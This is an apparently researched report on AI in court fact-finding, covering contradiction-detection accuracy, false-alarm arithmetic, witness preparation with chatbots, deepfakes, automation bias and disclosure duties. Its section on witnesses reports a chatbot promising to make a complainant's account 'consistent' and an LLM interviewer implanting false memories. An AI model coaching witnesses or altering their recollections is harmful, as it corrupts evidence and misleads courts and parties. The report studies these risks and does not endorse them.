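| Detector | Precision, same document | Recall, same document | Precision, two documents | Recall, two documents |
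|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o alone | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Both combined | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

The last two columns matter most for fraud cases, where the revealing contradiction is usually between an interview and an email or between two witnesses. It follows from the percentages that 51 of the 306 pairs in the two-document test were real contradictions. The combined system found 39 of them, missed the other 12 and raised 20 false alarms.

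Finding inconsistencies is hard because rules that appear to conflict may be compatible. The system flagged a contradiction between a rule that summaries go automatically to the other side "upon submission" and a rule that senior staff must approve them before submission. Both rules can apply because approval comes first. The system also missed a conflict between a clause requiring a supplier to return or destroy confidential papers when a contract ends and another allowing the supplier to disclose them immediately.

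Witness evidence is probably even harder. The researchers told the model to make the contradictions direct and to avoid words such as "may" and "sometimes", but witnesses often hedge. The recall figures may also be too high, because a contradiction that nobody planted and no detector found did not count as a miss. However, GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would probably do better.

### Why most warnings can be false

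A real file contains far more pairs of statements than these 306. A set of *n* statements makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3,000 statements make 4,498,500. Suppose 50 of these pairs are contradictions, and a tool catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pairs. The judge would get 45 correct warnings and about 4,500 false ones. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 150 hours.

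The tool is very accurate on each pair, but there are so many harmless pairs that even a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms. Filtering reduces the number of pairs the tool has to check. If the filter keeps the five closest matches for each statement, at most 15,000 pairs remain. However, the filter will also remove some real contradictions because their wording is too different. For example, "Nobody raised a problem" and "please see the query from accounts below" have few words in common. The table assumes that the filter keeps 40 of the 50 real contradictions.

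| Assumption | Pairs checked | Real contradictions flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 0.1% of harmless pairs flagged | 4,498,500 | 45 | about 4,500 | 1% |
| Filter, 0.1% of harmless pairs flagged | 15,000 | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| Filter, 1% of harmless pairs flagged | 15,000 | 36 | 150 | 19% |
| Filter, LegalWiz's two-document rates | 15,000 | 31 | about 1,170 | 3% |

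The estimate in the second row is too optimistic. The two members of each pair left after filtering resemble each other, so these pairs are harder to judge than random ones, and the tool will get more of them wrong. The estimate in the last row is probably too pessimistic, because the LegalWiz test consisted mainly of pairs that at least one detector had already flagged as suspicious. A buyer should therefore ask for error rates on the pairs left after filtering, in documents like those the court handles.

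A second filter can shorten the list again. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of doing this. The study used 449 documents containing one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent documents. GPT-4o listed the sentences it classed as contradictory, the software deleted them from the document, and the process repeated until the model found no more. A final prompt then instructed the model to keep only the sentences that were truly inconsistent.

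This last step cut the list from an average of 6.40 sentences to 2.31, but it also removed 9.2% of the correct sentences the model had found. In joined documents that each contained two inconsistent sentences, the loss rose to 34.2%. One likely reason is that the model saw only the list at this stage, so it could not recognise a contradiction if the other half was not on the list.

A filter with these results would reduce the 186 warnings in the third row of the table to about 67. Of the 36 real contradictions on the list, 33 would remain at the lower rate of loss and 24 at the higher rate. The judge could check 67 warnings in an afternoon. But between 17 and 26 of the original 50 contradictions would be missing, so a short list is no evidence that the rest of the file is consistent.

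GPT-4o also wrongly flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents as contradictory, while catching 76.3% of the inconsistent ones. When Tan and colleagues had it review its own answers, false alarms fell to 14.4%, but it caught only 67.0% of the inconsistent documents. A court choosing a setting for such a tool has to decide which mistake is worse. A judge who reads the file anyway can tolerate missed contradictions better than thousands of false alarms. For defence lawyers looking for the one email that helps their client, catching more contradictions may be worth the extra false alarms.

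### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Some conflicts appear only when three or more facts are considered together. The director says he was in Leeds all day on 3 March. A form records his approval of a payment that afternoon. According to a technical manual, the approval system works only from computers in the London office. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can be true only if someone else used his account. Checking every group of three among 3,000 statements would take about 4.5 billion comparisons, so a tool has to work out which statements are related and compare only those.

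A test from China suggests that this kind of work is difficult for models. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,521 test items built from real environmental enforcement cases, with inspection records, interview transcripts and laboratory reports. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for the five models that did best overall.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
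| Extracting evidence from several sources | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| Identifying the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| Combining evidence from several sources | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| Finding contradictions | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |

GPT-5.5 was excellent at extracting evidence but poor at judging whether it was consistent. In one farm wastewater case, the models had to consider where the inspectors took the sample, whether the treatment plant was running and whether the inspectors had followed the rapid-test procedure. The inconsistency depended on what each fact implied about the others, because no sentence directly contradicted another.

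Letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably help. Across the whole benchmark, it raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score from 58.2 to 60.2 but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's, from 66.3 to 65.9. The scores do not measure the share of contradictions caught, and Yang and colleagues used another LLM to mark the open-ended answers, so a score of 26 does not mean that a tool would miss three-quarters of the conflicts in a fraud file. But the gap between the extraction and contradiction scores is still large enough to matter. The models in TriBench-Ko did better on evidence, but they only had to accept or reject a link they were given.

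### From a difference to a finding of fact

Even if the tool finds that the director's interview differs from his email, the court must still decide what he knew. Software helps less at each successive stage of that decision.

| Conclusion | In the director's case | What a tool can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts differ | He said there was no warning before April, but forwarded one on 5 March | It can find the pair and show both passages |
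| The difference is material | The warning bears on whether he knew the supplier was false | It can collect other documents on the same point |
| The witness is unreliable | He lied, forgot or misunderstood the question | It can list his other accounts in date order |
| The fact is or is not proved | He knew in March that the supplier did not exist | It can retrieve the evidence on both sides |

Even the first conclusion needs checking against the originals. If the investigator asked whether the auditors had raised a problem, the interviewee's answer does not conflict with the email. A tool that reduces the interview to separate statements can easily omit the question.

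Whether a difference is material depends on the legal test and on what the parties dispute. A disagreement between two witnesses about the colour of a folder usually doesn't matter, but it would matter a great deal if the only forged invoices were in the red folder. A tool can guess which differences are important, but it does so by applying a view of the case, and Quebec's guidelines reserve that normative selection for judges.

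The email also shows why a witness's reliability is a separate question from whether a fact is proved. It shows that the director's interview answer was false, which damages him as a witness, but it also supports his defence. The court could disbelieve what he said in interview and still not be sure of his guilt. A tool that counted contradictions and lowered his credibility score would miss the email's support for his defence.

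English criminal law already guards against part of this mistake. Following *R v Lucas* (1981), judges warn juries in suitable cases that a defendant's lie does not by itself prove guilt, because innocent people sometimes lie out of panic or shame, or to strengthen a true defence. An unexplained inconsistency is even weaker evidence of guilt than a proved lie.

### Inconsistency and lying

Honest people contradict themselves because their memories change. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question using the word "hit". A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group and 14% of the "hit" group remembered seeing broken glass, though the film showed none. A witness can therefore give two different accounts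 in good faith if interviewers word their questions differently.

Liars can be very consistent. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall have suggested that liars tend to repeat a prepared story, while honest people reconstruct the event each time and so add, drop and change details. If this is right, a tool that rates consistent accounts as more credible could favour a well-rehearsed liar.

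A contradiction may be weak evidence that a witness is lying. Suppose that 20 of 100 witnesses are lying, and that over several long interviews 90% of the liars and 80% of the honest witnesses contradict themselves at least once. Then 18 liars and 64 honest witnesses contradict themselves, so finding a contradiction raises the chance that a witness is lying only from 20% to about 22%.

A contradiction that honest people rarely make is much stronger evidence. If 45% of liars but only 5% of honest witnesses deny ever having met someone they worked with for years, that denial raises the chance that a witness is lying from 20% to 69%. Judges estimate such differences from the circumstances, the witness's explanation and their own experience of how people behave. Nobody has measured these differences for most situations, so a tool has no sound basis for turning a list of contradictions into a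 probability of lying. Better software could make the problem worse, because a tool that finds every small discrepancy will find some in nearly every honest witness's evidence.

In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a High Court judge drew on research on memory to suggest that courts in commercial cases should rely mainly on documents and known facts, and little on what witnesses recall. The Court of Appeal said in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that this was not a general rule and that judges must weigh all the evidence. Contradiction tools fit the *Gestmin* approach well when they direct the judge from a recollection to a document written at the time, but badly when they present two recollections from years later as if either could settle the point.

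### Witnesses who prepare with AI

AI can also change a witness's evidence before any tool checks it for inconsistencies. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerned a rape trial in which the complainant, the only prosecution witness, had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. A download of the complainant's phone contained a summary of their account and 24 likely questions with suggested answers. The AI text included a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The trial judge decided that a fair trial was impossible and stopped the case.

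The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June and ordered a retrial. English law forbids anyone to coach a witness, partly because even an honest witness may unconsciously adjust their account towards one that seems better. But the complainant had apparently given their main evidence in a police interview recorded years earlier, before using AI. The jury could compare the later answers with the AI documents and decide how far to trust those answers. Everything the AI had suggested was available, whereas human coaching usually takes place in private and leaves an incomplete record.

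A phone or chat history will not always show what happened. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a civil dispute about a man's burial, two witnesses said a "digital assistant" (ChatGPT) had helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. They told the court it had not changed their words, but the court did not have their first drafts and could not check. According to the law firm CMS, the judge treated their evidence with caution because he could not be sure it was in their own words. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises lawyers who tidy a statement with a chatbot to keep the first draft, which might have settled the question in *Godwin*.

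Rehearsing with a chatbot may affect a person's memory as well as their style. Proctor cites an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of which were misleading. Those interviewed by an LLM chatbot immediately formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group. Someone who has rehearsed with a chatbot may therefore sincerely believe they remember a detail that the chatbot introduced.

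Using AI to prepare a witness statement also weakens the method described above, because it can remove the differences that a contradiction tool is meant to detect. If the director gives a chatbot his interview and the email of 5 March and asks for a consistent statement, it may suggest that he "did not regard the clerk's query as a problem". The tool will then find nothing, even though he might never have thought of that explanation before.

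A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, set out to decide whether lawyers' use of AI in court documents needed new rules (interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, 2026). Its final report of October 2026 recommends that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the group wanted to focus on the result of using AI, whatever the tool, to keep the evidence in the witness's own words.

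Expert witnesses could still use AI for substantive content, but would have to declare it in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. One judge has already told experts to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Lawyers would have no general duty to declare AI use in written arguments or to name their tools, because they remain professionally responsible for what they submit (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*).

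The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn these recommendations into a practice direction. The hardest word to apply is "influenced". Lawyers worry that even routine preparation and research might count as influence, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Suppose the director asks an AI tool for a timeline of his emails, reads it and then writes his statement unaided. If the timeline omitted the email of 5 March and he therefore forgot it, AI has influenced the substance of the statement even though it wrote none of it. The interim proposal would have covered "generating the content", which included rephrasing, so it could have caught even a tool that only improved a witness's English.

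The recommendations do not cover criminal trials. In *FGD* the Court of Appeal suggested that the police, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee might consider how to regulate AI in criminal trials. It said that, for now, both sides should firmly discourage witnesses from using AI to prepare their evidence.

### Deepfakes and machine-generated evidence

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI. In *Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge found in September 2025 that the claimants had submitted a deepfake video as the testimony of a real witness, and dismissed their case. If a fake recording of the finance director entered the fraud file, a contradiction tool could report that it conflicted with his emails, but could not identify from the words alone which was genuine. The court would need other evidence, such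 as the original file, the device that recorded it and testimony from someone who was present. The director might also claim that a genuine recording was fake, and the same kinds of evidence would help the court test his claim.

American federal rulemakers have concentrated instead on evidence that a party openly presents as machine output. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet Rule 702. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The rulemakers published the draft in August 2025, and public comments closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable no version could take effect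 before December 2027.

Rule 707 would not cover deepfakes, because a person who submits one presents it as a genuine recording. The committee that drafted the rule also prepared a separate text on deepfakes but held it back from publication. Under that text, the party alleging a fake would first have to produce some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This would stop a defendant from forcing a long technical inquiry merely by alleging a deepfake.

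If the company's lawyers offered a contradiction tool's analysis as evidence that the director had lied, the draft Rule 707 would require them to show that the method was reliable for that purpose. None of the experiments described here tested whether software can tell a lie from an honest mistake. The rule would not cover a judge who ran the same tool in private, because it applies only to evidence that a party offers.

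## Whether a judge's checking catches the tool's errors

When a judge runs a contradiction tool in private, the parties depend on the judge's duty to verify its output. That duty protects them only if checking catches the tool's errors. Researchers have tested this on law students and laypeople, and less directly on judges.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, as when a tool wrongly reports that the finance director approved a payment after the accounts clerk's warning and the judge believes it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, as when the tool correctly reports that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge dismisses the warning as another false alarm. A court needs to measure both, because a judge who rejected everything would never accept an error but would get nothing from the tool.

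Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced it to how people divide their attention, and adds that LLMs' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a computer system wrongly warned against a drug.

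Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees, even after reconsidering. In a German experiment published in 2006, lawyers rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. A judge who checks a tool's proposed sentence and rejects it as too long can therefore still impose a longer sentence than they would have chosen without the tool.

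### The Los Angeles experiment

The most thorough test of checking in court work concerns unpaid consumer debts. If a defendant does not respond to a claim, the court can give the claimant a default judgment, meaning a win without a trial. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so court staff have to find the defects in the claims themselves. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and have about four minutes for each.

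Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had given default judgment to companies that buy debts. They found that human review without AI had missed many defects. In 4% of cases, a defect such as a claim brought too late should have prevented judgment altogether. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the claimant should have corrected the papers first.

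The researchers then built an assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. It checks each case against seven legal requirements, in these steps:

1. Software converts the scanned pages to text and retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to a requirement.
2. An LLM, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables needed to decide whether the case meets the requirement.
3. The software looks for each quotation in the original document. It discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with the exact original wording.
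4. The model writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation based on the surviving quotations. The user can open each one on its page.

The software checks the quotations before the model writes its explanation, so the model does not work from invented ones. The model can still misread a real quotation or miss an important page.

In the trial, 66 law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed up to 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant, and compared 204 case reviews from each group. Three law student assistants separately reviewed each case, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

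| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim brought in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
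| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the assistant made students 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The share of correct answers rose from about 88% to 94%, so the students made little more than half as many errors. The time they took for each requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students wrongly failed valid paperwork about 144 times when working alone and about 76 times with the assistant. They also imply that students missed 22 of the 89 defects alone and 14 with the assistant. Six of the eight extra defects caught with the assistant concerned a single requirement, that the request match the original claim.

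Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing how often assisted and unassisted students were right in the cases where the assistant's recommendation was wrong. The assisted students got most of these cases right, but generally somewhat fewer than the unassisted students did. In a few cases for each requirement, the assistant therefore seems to have led students into an error they would not have made alone. Its correct advice prevented errors in a larger number of cases.

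The last column of the table is the most relevant to the duty to verify. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time and the students who checked its work about 94%, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the students corrected most of the assistant's hundred or so mistakes but their final answers still contained about 90, they must also have overruled at least 35 correct recommendations. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people review simple cases, but weak evidence that human review makes the AI's answers more accurate.

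### Would the result hold in a contested fraud case?

The Los Angeles files averaged about 55 pages and contained an answer for each of the seven requirements. The gains were largest where students had to search several pages for a specific fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a person can check an answer faster than they can find it. In the finance director's case, this applies to the date he approved a payment, but not to whether he knew the supplier was false.

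Researchers also have no known correct answer to compare with a judge's finding in a fraud trial. Even on the fixed Los Angeles requirements, pairs of trained reviewers disagreed on up to 12% of cases. If two judges disagree about the director's honesty, researchers cannot determine by vote which of them relied too much on the tool.

Judges might catch more or fewer of the assistant's errors than the students did. The students were new to the work, so experienced court staff might catch more. But the students had more than twice the usual time, and an explicit checklist that may have improved their accuracy by itself. They also used the assistant for only one session, and over-reliance may grow over months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court that could measure this.

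A contested case is safer in one respect, because the director's barrister may catch a mistake that the judge misses, whereas most of the Los Angeles debtors never took part in their cases.

### Judges who receive risk scores

American judges have used algorithmic risk scores for years to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research, concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most, and found no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

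The best study cited is the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their decisions led to wrongful release and unnecessary restriction at about the same rates as decisions by judges who did not see the recommendations. In Virginia, risk scores influenced sentencing less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges had grown complacent.

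However, a judge who overrides a score may not have caught an error. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm by overriding it. They were less likely than the others to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will offend. In Virginia, overrides were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

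Prison officials in Catalonia have accepted such advice far more readily. Agudo and colleagues report that they disagreed with the RisCanvi risk tool only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests that officials did not check the high-risk ratings carefully, but it does not prove automation bias, since most of the tool's ratings may have been reasonable.

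The reassuring American results on risk scores may not carry over to LLMs. A risk score is a single number, which a judge at a bail hearing considers alongside the charges, the defendant and the arguments of two lawyers. A judge who disagrees with the score usually knows why. An AI summary, however, can be the source of the facts from which the judge first forms a view. If the summary omits a relevant document, such as a director's email to the solicitor, a judge relying on it has no reason to disagree with it.

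### An experiment with 1,559 sitting judges

The largest experiment with judges and an LLM took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received the tool and nine hours of lectures on using and checking it. The second received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

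The trained judges used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges received the tool and training in the first wave, and the courts resolved 6.3% more cases. If those judges alone produced the increase, each would have needed to resolve roughly 30% more cases, which is a lot for a tool they opened about three times a fortnight.

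The study did not measure whether judges caught wrong output. The researchers used appeals as one sign of quality, and the appeal rate fell by less than 1%. But litigants appeal only if they notice something to complain about, and it will take years to see how many decisions higher courts reverse. The researchers also had an LLM compare judgments from before and after the training. It slightly favoured the trained judges' later judgments, and two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices about 70% of the time. But a reader comparing two judgments for clarity and reasoning would not notice a fact that the tool had left out of both the summary and the judgment.

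Records of what judges typed show that they used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked the tool for something closer to judging, such as the right decision, the reasoning for it or an order written without much input from them. The tool's instructions described it as a helpful assistant, and the judges remained responsible for every decision, but many still asked for the kind of output that courts elsewhere forbid.

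Training improved this somewhat. Trained judges used the tool more for editing and summarising and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify. Steering judges away from output they cannot easily check may help more than telling them to check harder. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, and The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that current models make fewer such errors. Fewer errors would help the parties, but judges would also have less reason to watch for those that remain.

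### Which errors survive the check

Suppose a tool's summary of the fraud file contains 400 statements, and 8 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 75% of the errors, about the share of defects that the unassisted Los Angeles students caught, would find 6 and miss 2.

This is an average. If the reviewer has a 75% chance of catching each error independently, the chance of catching all 8 is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. To be 95% sure of a clean summary, the reviewer would need about a 99.4% chance of catching each error. A careful reviewer also strikes out some correct statements by mistake, about 4 of the 392 if the rate is 1%.

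It also matters which 2 errors remain, because some are much easier to catch than others. A wrong date or sum is obvious to anyone who opens the document. But a statement that the director "knew of the auditor's doubts by 5 March" might cite a genuine email of that date on which he was one of thirty people copied in. The email doesn't prove that he read it, but a reviewer who sees his name and the doubts may accept the statement. The table is based on six errors that are easy to catch and two that are hard.

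| Kind of error | Errors | Chance of catching each | Expected to be caught | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, sum or name | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong inference from a real document | 2 | 15% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| **All** | **8** | **75%** | **6.0** | **2.0** |

The reviewer still catches 75% of the errors overall, but nearly all the ones missed are about what the director knew. A mistake about his knowledge could decide the verdict, whereas a £400 mistake in a total of £1.2 million would make no difference.

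A second reviewer would help less if they tended to miss the same errors as the first. If the second person also catches 75% and the two miss errors independently, 0.5 errors remain on average, but about 1.5 remain if both are good at checking dates and poor at checking inferences, as in the table. Someone with a different reason to look, such as the director's barrister, would be more useful than a second clerk with the same habits.

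People also choose what to check in ways that make plausible errors more likely to be missed. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Others considered the consequences of a mistake, which is a better rule for a judge. Prior beliefs can also affect the choice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to follow an algorithm when it rated Black defendants high-risk or white defendants low-risk. A judge who already suspects the director may check the statements that help the director and skip the others.

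The judge could therefore check the statements that matter most to the decision. If 30 of the 400 statements bear on what the director knew, and reading the source and surrounding messages takes five minutes for each, the check would take two and a half hours. But it would not catch omissions, such as the missing email to the solicitor.

### Do citations make people check?

Most legal AI tools offer links to sources as their main safeguard. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for these links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictitious LLM, varying whether each answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to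 follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

A judge should therefore prefer a tool that cites the source page to one that explains its reasoning persuasively. Even without opening the source, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

Links are a weak check because people seldom open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references, and no other system had a higher rate. Users were still satisfied with the answers. Some people may even treat the presence of a citation as proof that the answer is right. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues that the citation then gives them no further chance to spot a mistake.

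Leaving links unopened is dangerous because many citations distort their sources. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found this in 30.6% of the citations in answers from AI search systems. A reader who opened 12 of 100 such citations at random would find about 4 of the 31 bad ones. Tools that search a fixed case file may do better than systems that search the web, but a court would have to measure this.

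More detailed citations do not solve the problem of time. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in an AI answer with the evidence for it in the source. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text in much the same way. Time pressure was one reason, and judges with many waiting cases face it too. The Los Angeles assistant put the quotation next to the recommendation and required an answer on each point. This design probably contributed to the better result there, though the trial did not test it separately.

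### Forming a view first

Quebec's checklist includes the precaution of working out an analysis before consulting the tool, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as a way to make people engage with the evidence. Some services reverse this order. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, the American Arbitration Association has launched an AI arbitrator that works with a person whose role is "to review and validate the AI's output".

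Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's assessment. They asked 150 laypeople in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong in the last case. One group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment. The other saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment.

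In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing its assessment answered correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. This is strong evidence of anchoring. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% answered correctly. The other group scored 34.2% on the same task, a difference too small to rule out chance.

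Only 25 of the 150 people agreed with the AI's wrong conclusion, but 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt because the AI had made them unsure of evidence that pointed clearly one way. A reviewer who rejects a tool's conclusion may still lose confidence in their own judgment, and a court that counts only how often reviewers agree with the tool will miss this effect.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found the same pattern when participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. Judging first again gave no lasting protection. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

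The participants were not judges, and the AI gave a verdict, which most court rules would not allow. A judge who has written down reasons can also reread them, whereas the participants had recorded only a rating. Even so, the result suggests that forming a view first works best if people must explain any change of mind. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a third person resolve any disagreement between the human and the AI.

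Forming a view before seeing the tool's output is also more practical for a ruling or a sentence than for a 5,000-page file. With the file, the judge would have to do the reading that the summary was meant to save.

### Sample audits and planted errors

An audit thoroughly checks a random sample of finished work. The Los Angeles audit is the closest evidence of what this can achieve in a court. It found defects that the court's own reviewers had passed and gave the court a measured error rate, but each assistant spent about 14 minutes on a case, while court staff have four.

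Audits are much less useful for protecting an individual defendant. If an auditor checks 40 of the 400 statements in the fraud summary at random, there is a 43% chance that the sample contains none of the 8 errors. Courts would do better to audit a tool across many cases, with extra checks on the statements that mattered most to the decision. The auditor should also start from the file rather than the summary, or the audit will miss every omission.

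A court could test a judge's checking by planting 20 known mistakes in the summary of a training file and counting how many the judge finds. If the judge finds 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, although with only 20 mistakes the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If the judge also finds 6 genuine errors in the same summary, the estimated total of genuine errors is 6 / 0.75, or 8, so about 2 remain unfound.

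Agudo and colleagues used deliberately wrong output to study reviewers, but neither the Los Angeles nor the Pakistani experiment used planted errors to train reviewers or keep them alert. The method is promising but unproven as a safeguard. A judge's score on planted errors shows how well they catch real ones only if the planted errors are as hard to notice. For example, a judge who catches every wrong date in a test may still fail to notice a missing email. A court should plant errors only in training files, because a judge who misses one in a live case could carry it into the judgment.

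## Fair hearing, disclosure and who controls the tool

The finance director's barrister may notice errors that a judge's check has missed, but only in material the barrister can see. A judge who reads an AI summary in private and never mentions it loses that help.

### The argument for showing the parties

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The parties may know about, and answer, material that could influence the court's decision.
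2. An AI analysis of the case can be such material.
3. The parties must therefore be able to see the analysis and challenge it.

The first premise is settled law in Europe. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it even to material that judges gather themselves. In *Krčmář v Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court found a breach because the Czech Constitutional Court had rejected a property claim without showing the claimants documents it had collected on its own initiative.

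A late chance to comment on evidence may not be enough for a fair hearing. In *Mantovanelli v France* (1997), the parents of a woman who died after hospital treatment could comment on an expert's finished report, but they had no part in the interviews on which it was based. The expert had answered practically the same question the French court had to decide, in a technical field the judges did not know. The Strasbourg court found a breach because the report was likely to dominate the judges' view of the facts.

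The second premise is true of only some AI output. A list of invoices in date order gives the judge no information beyond what the parties have already filed. A report that compares the director's interview with his email of 5 March also uses only filed documents, but the comparison is an argument against him. A prosecutor would normally make that argument aloud, with the defence there to answer it.

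The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises support. The parties have a right to answer the point, but a judge can often put it to them without handing over the document that prompted it.

### The law clerk's memo

The usual argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they have never had to disclose their preparatory work, such as a law clerk's memo or a first draft. Based on this comparison, the Canadian Judicial Council does not normally require judges to reveal their own use of AI.

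The reply has good legal and practical support. In *Marc-Antoine v France* (2013), the parties had not seen a judge's draft decision, although it had gone to another member of the French court, who gives an independent opinion on each case. The Strasbourg court rejected the complaint because the draft was an internal working document. In practice, judges need to try out ideas they may abandon, and the losing side can challenge the published reasons. If every draft were open to inspection, many cases would produce a second dispute about how the judge had prepared.

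But the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct limits what judges may learn from their clerks. Judges may consult court staff if they make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving facts that are not in the record, and they may not investigate the facts independently, including online. So a court that treated AI exactly like a clerk would already have to keep some of the AI's output out of the judge's reasoning.

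A judge can also ask a clerk where a statement came from and expect an honest answer. A model will give an explanation too, but it may not match how the model produced the statement. A judge may also be relying on both at once, since a clerk may write the memo with AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges.

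### When the comparison fails

In *East of England Ambulance Service v Sanders* (2014), an employment tribunal hearing a disability claim looked up the claimant's medication online and questioned her about it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal's job was to decide on the parties' evidence, not to look for its own, and sent the case to a different panel.

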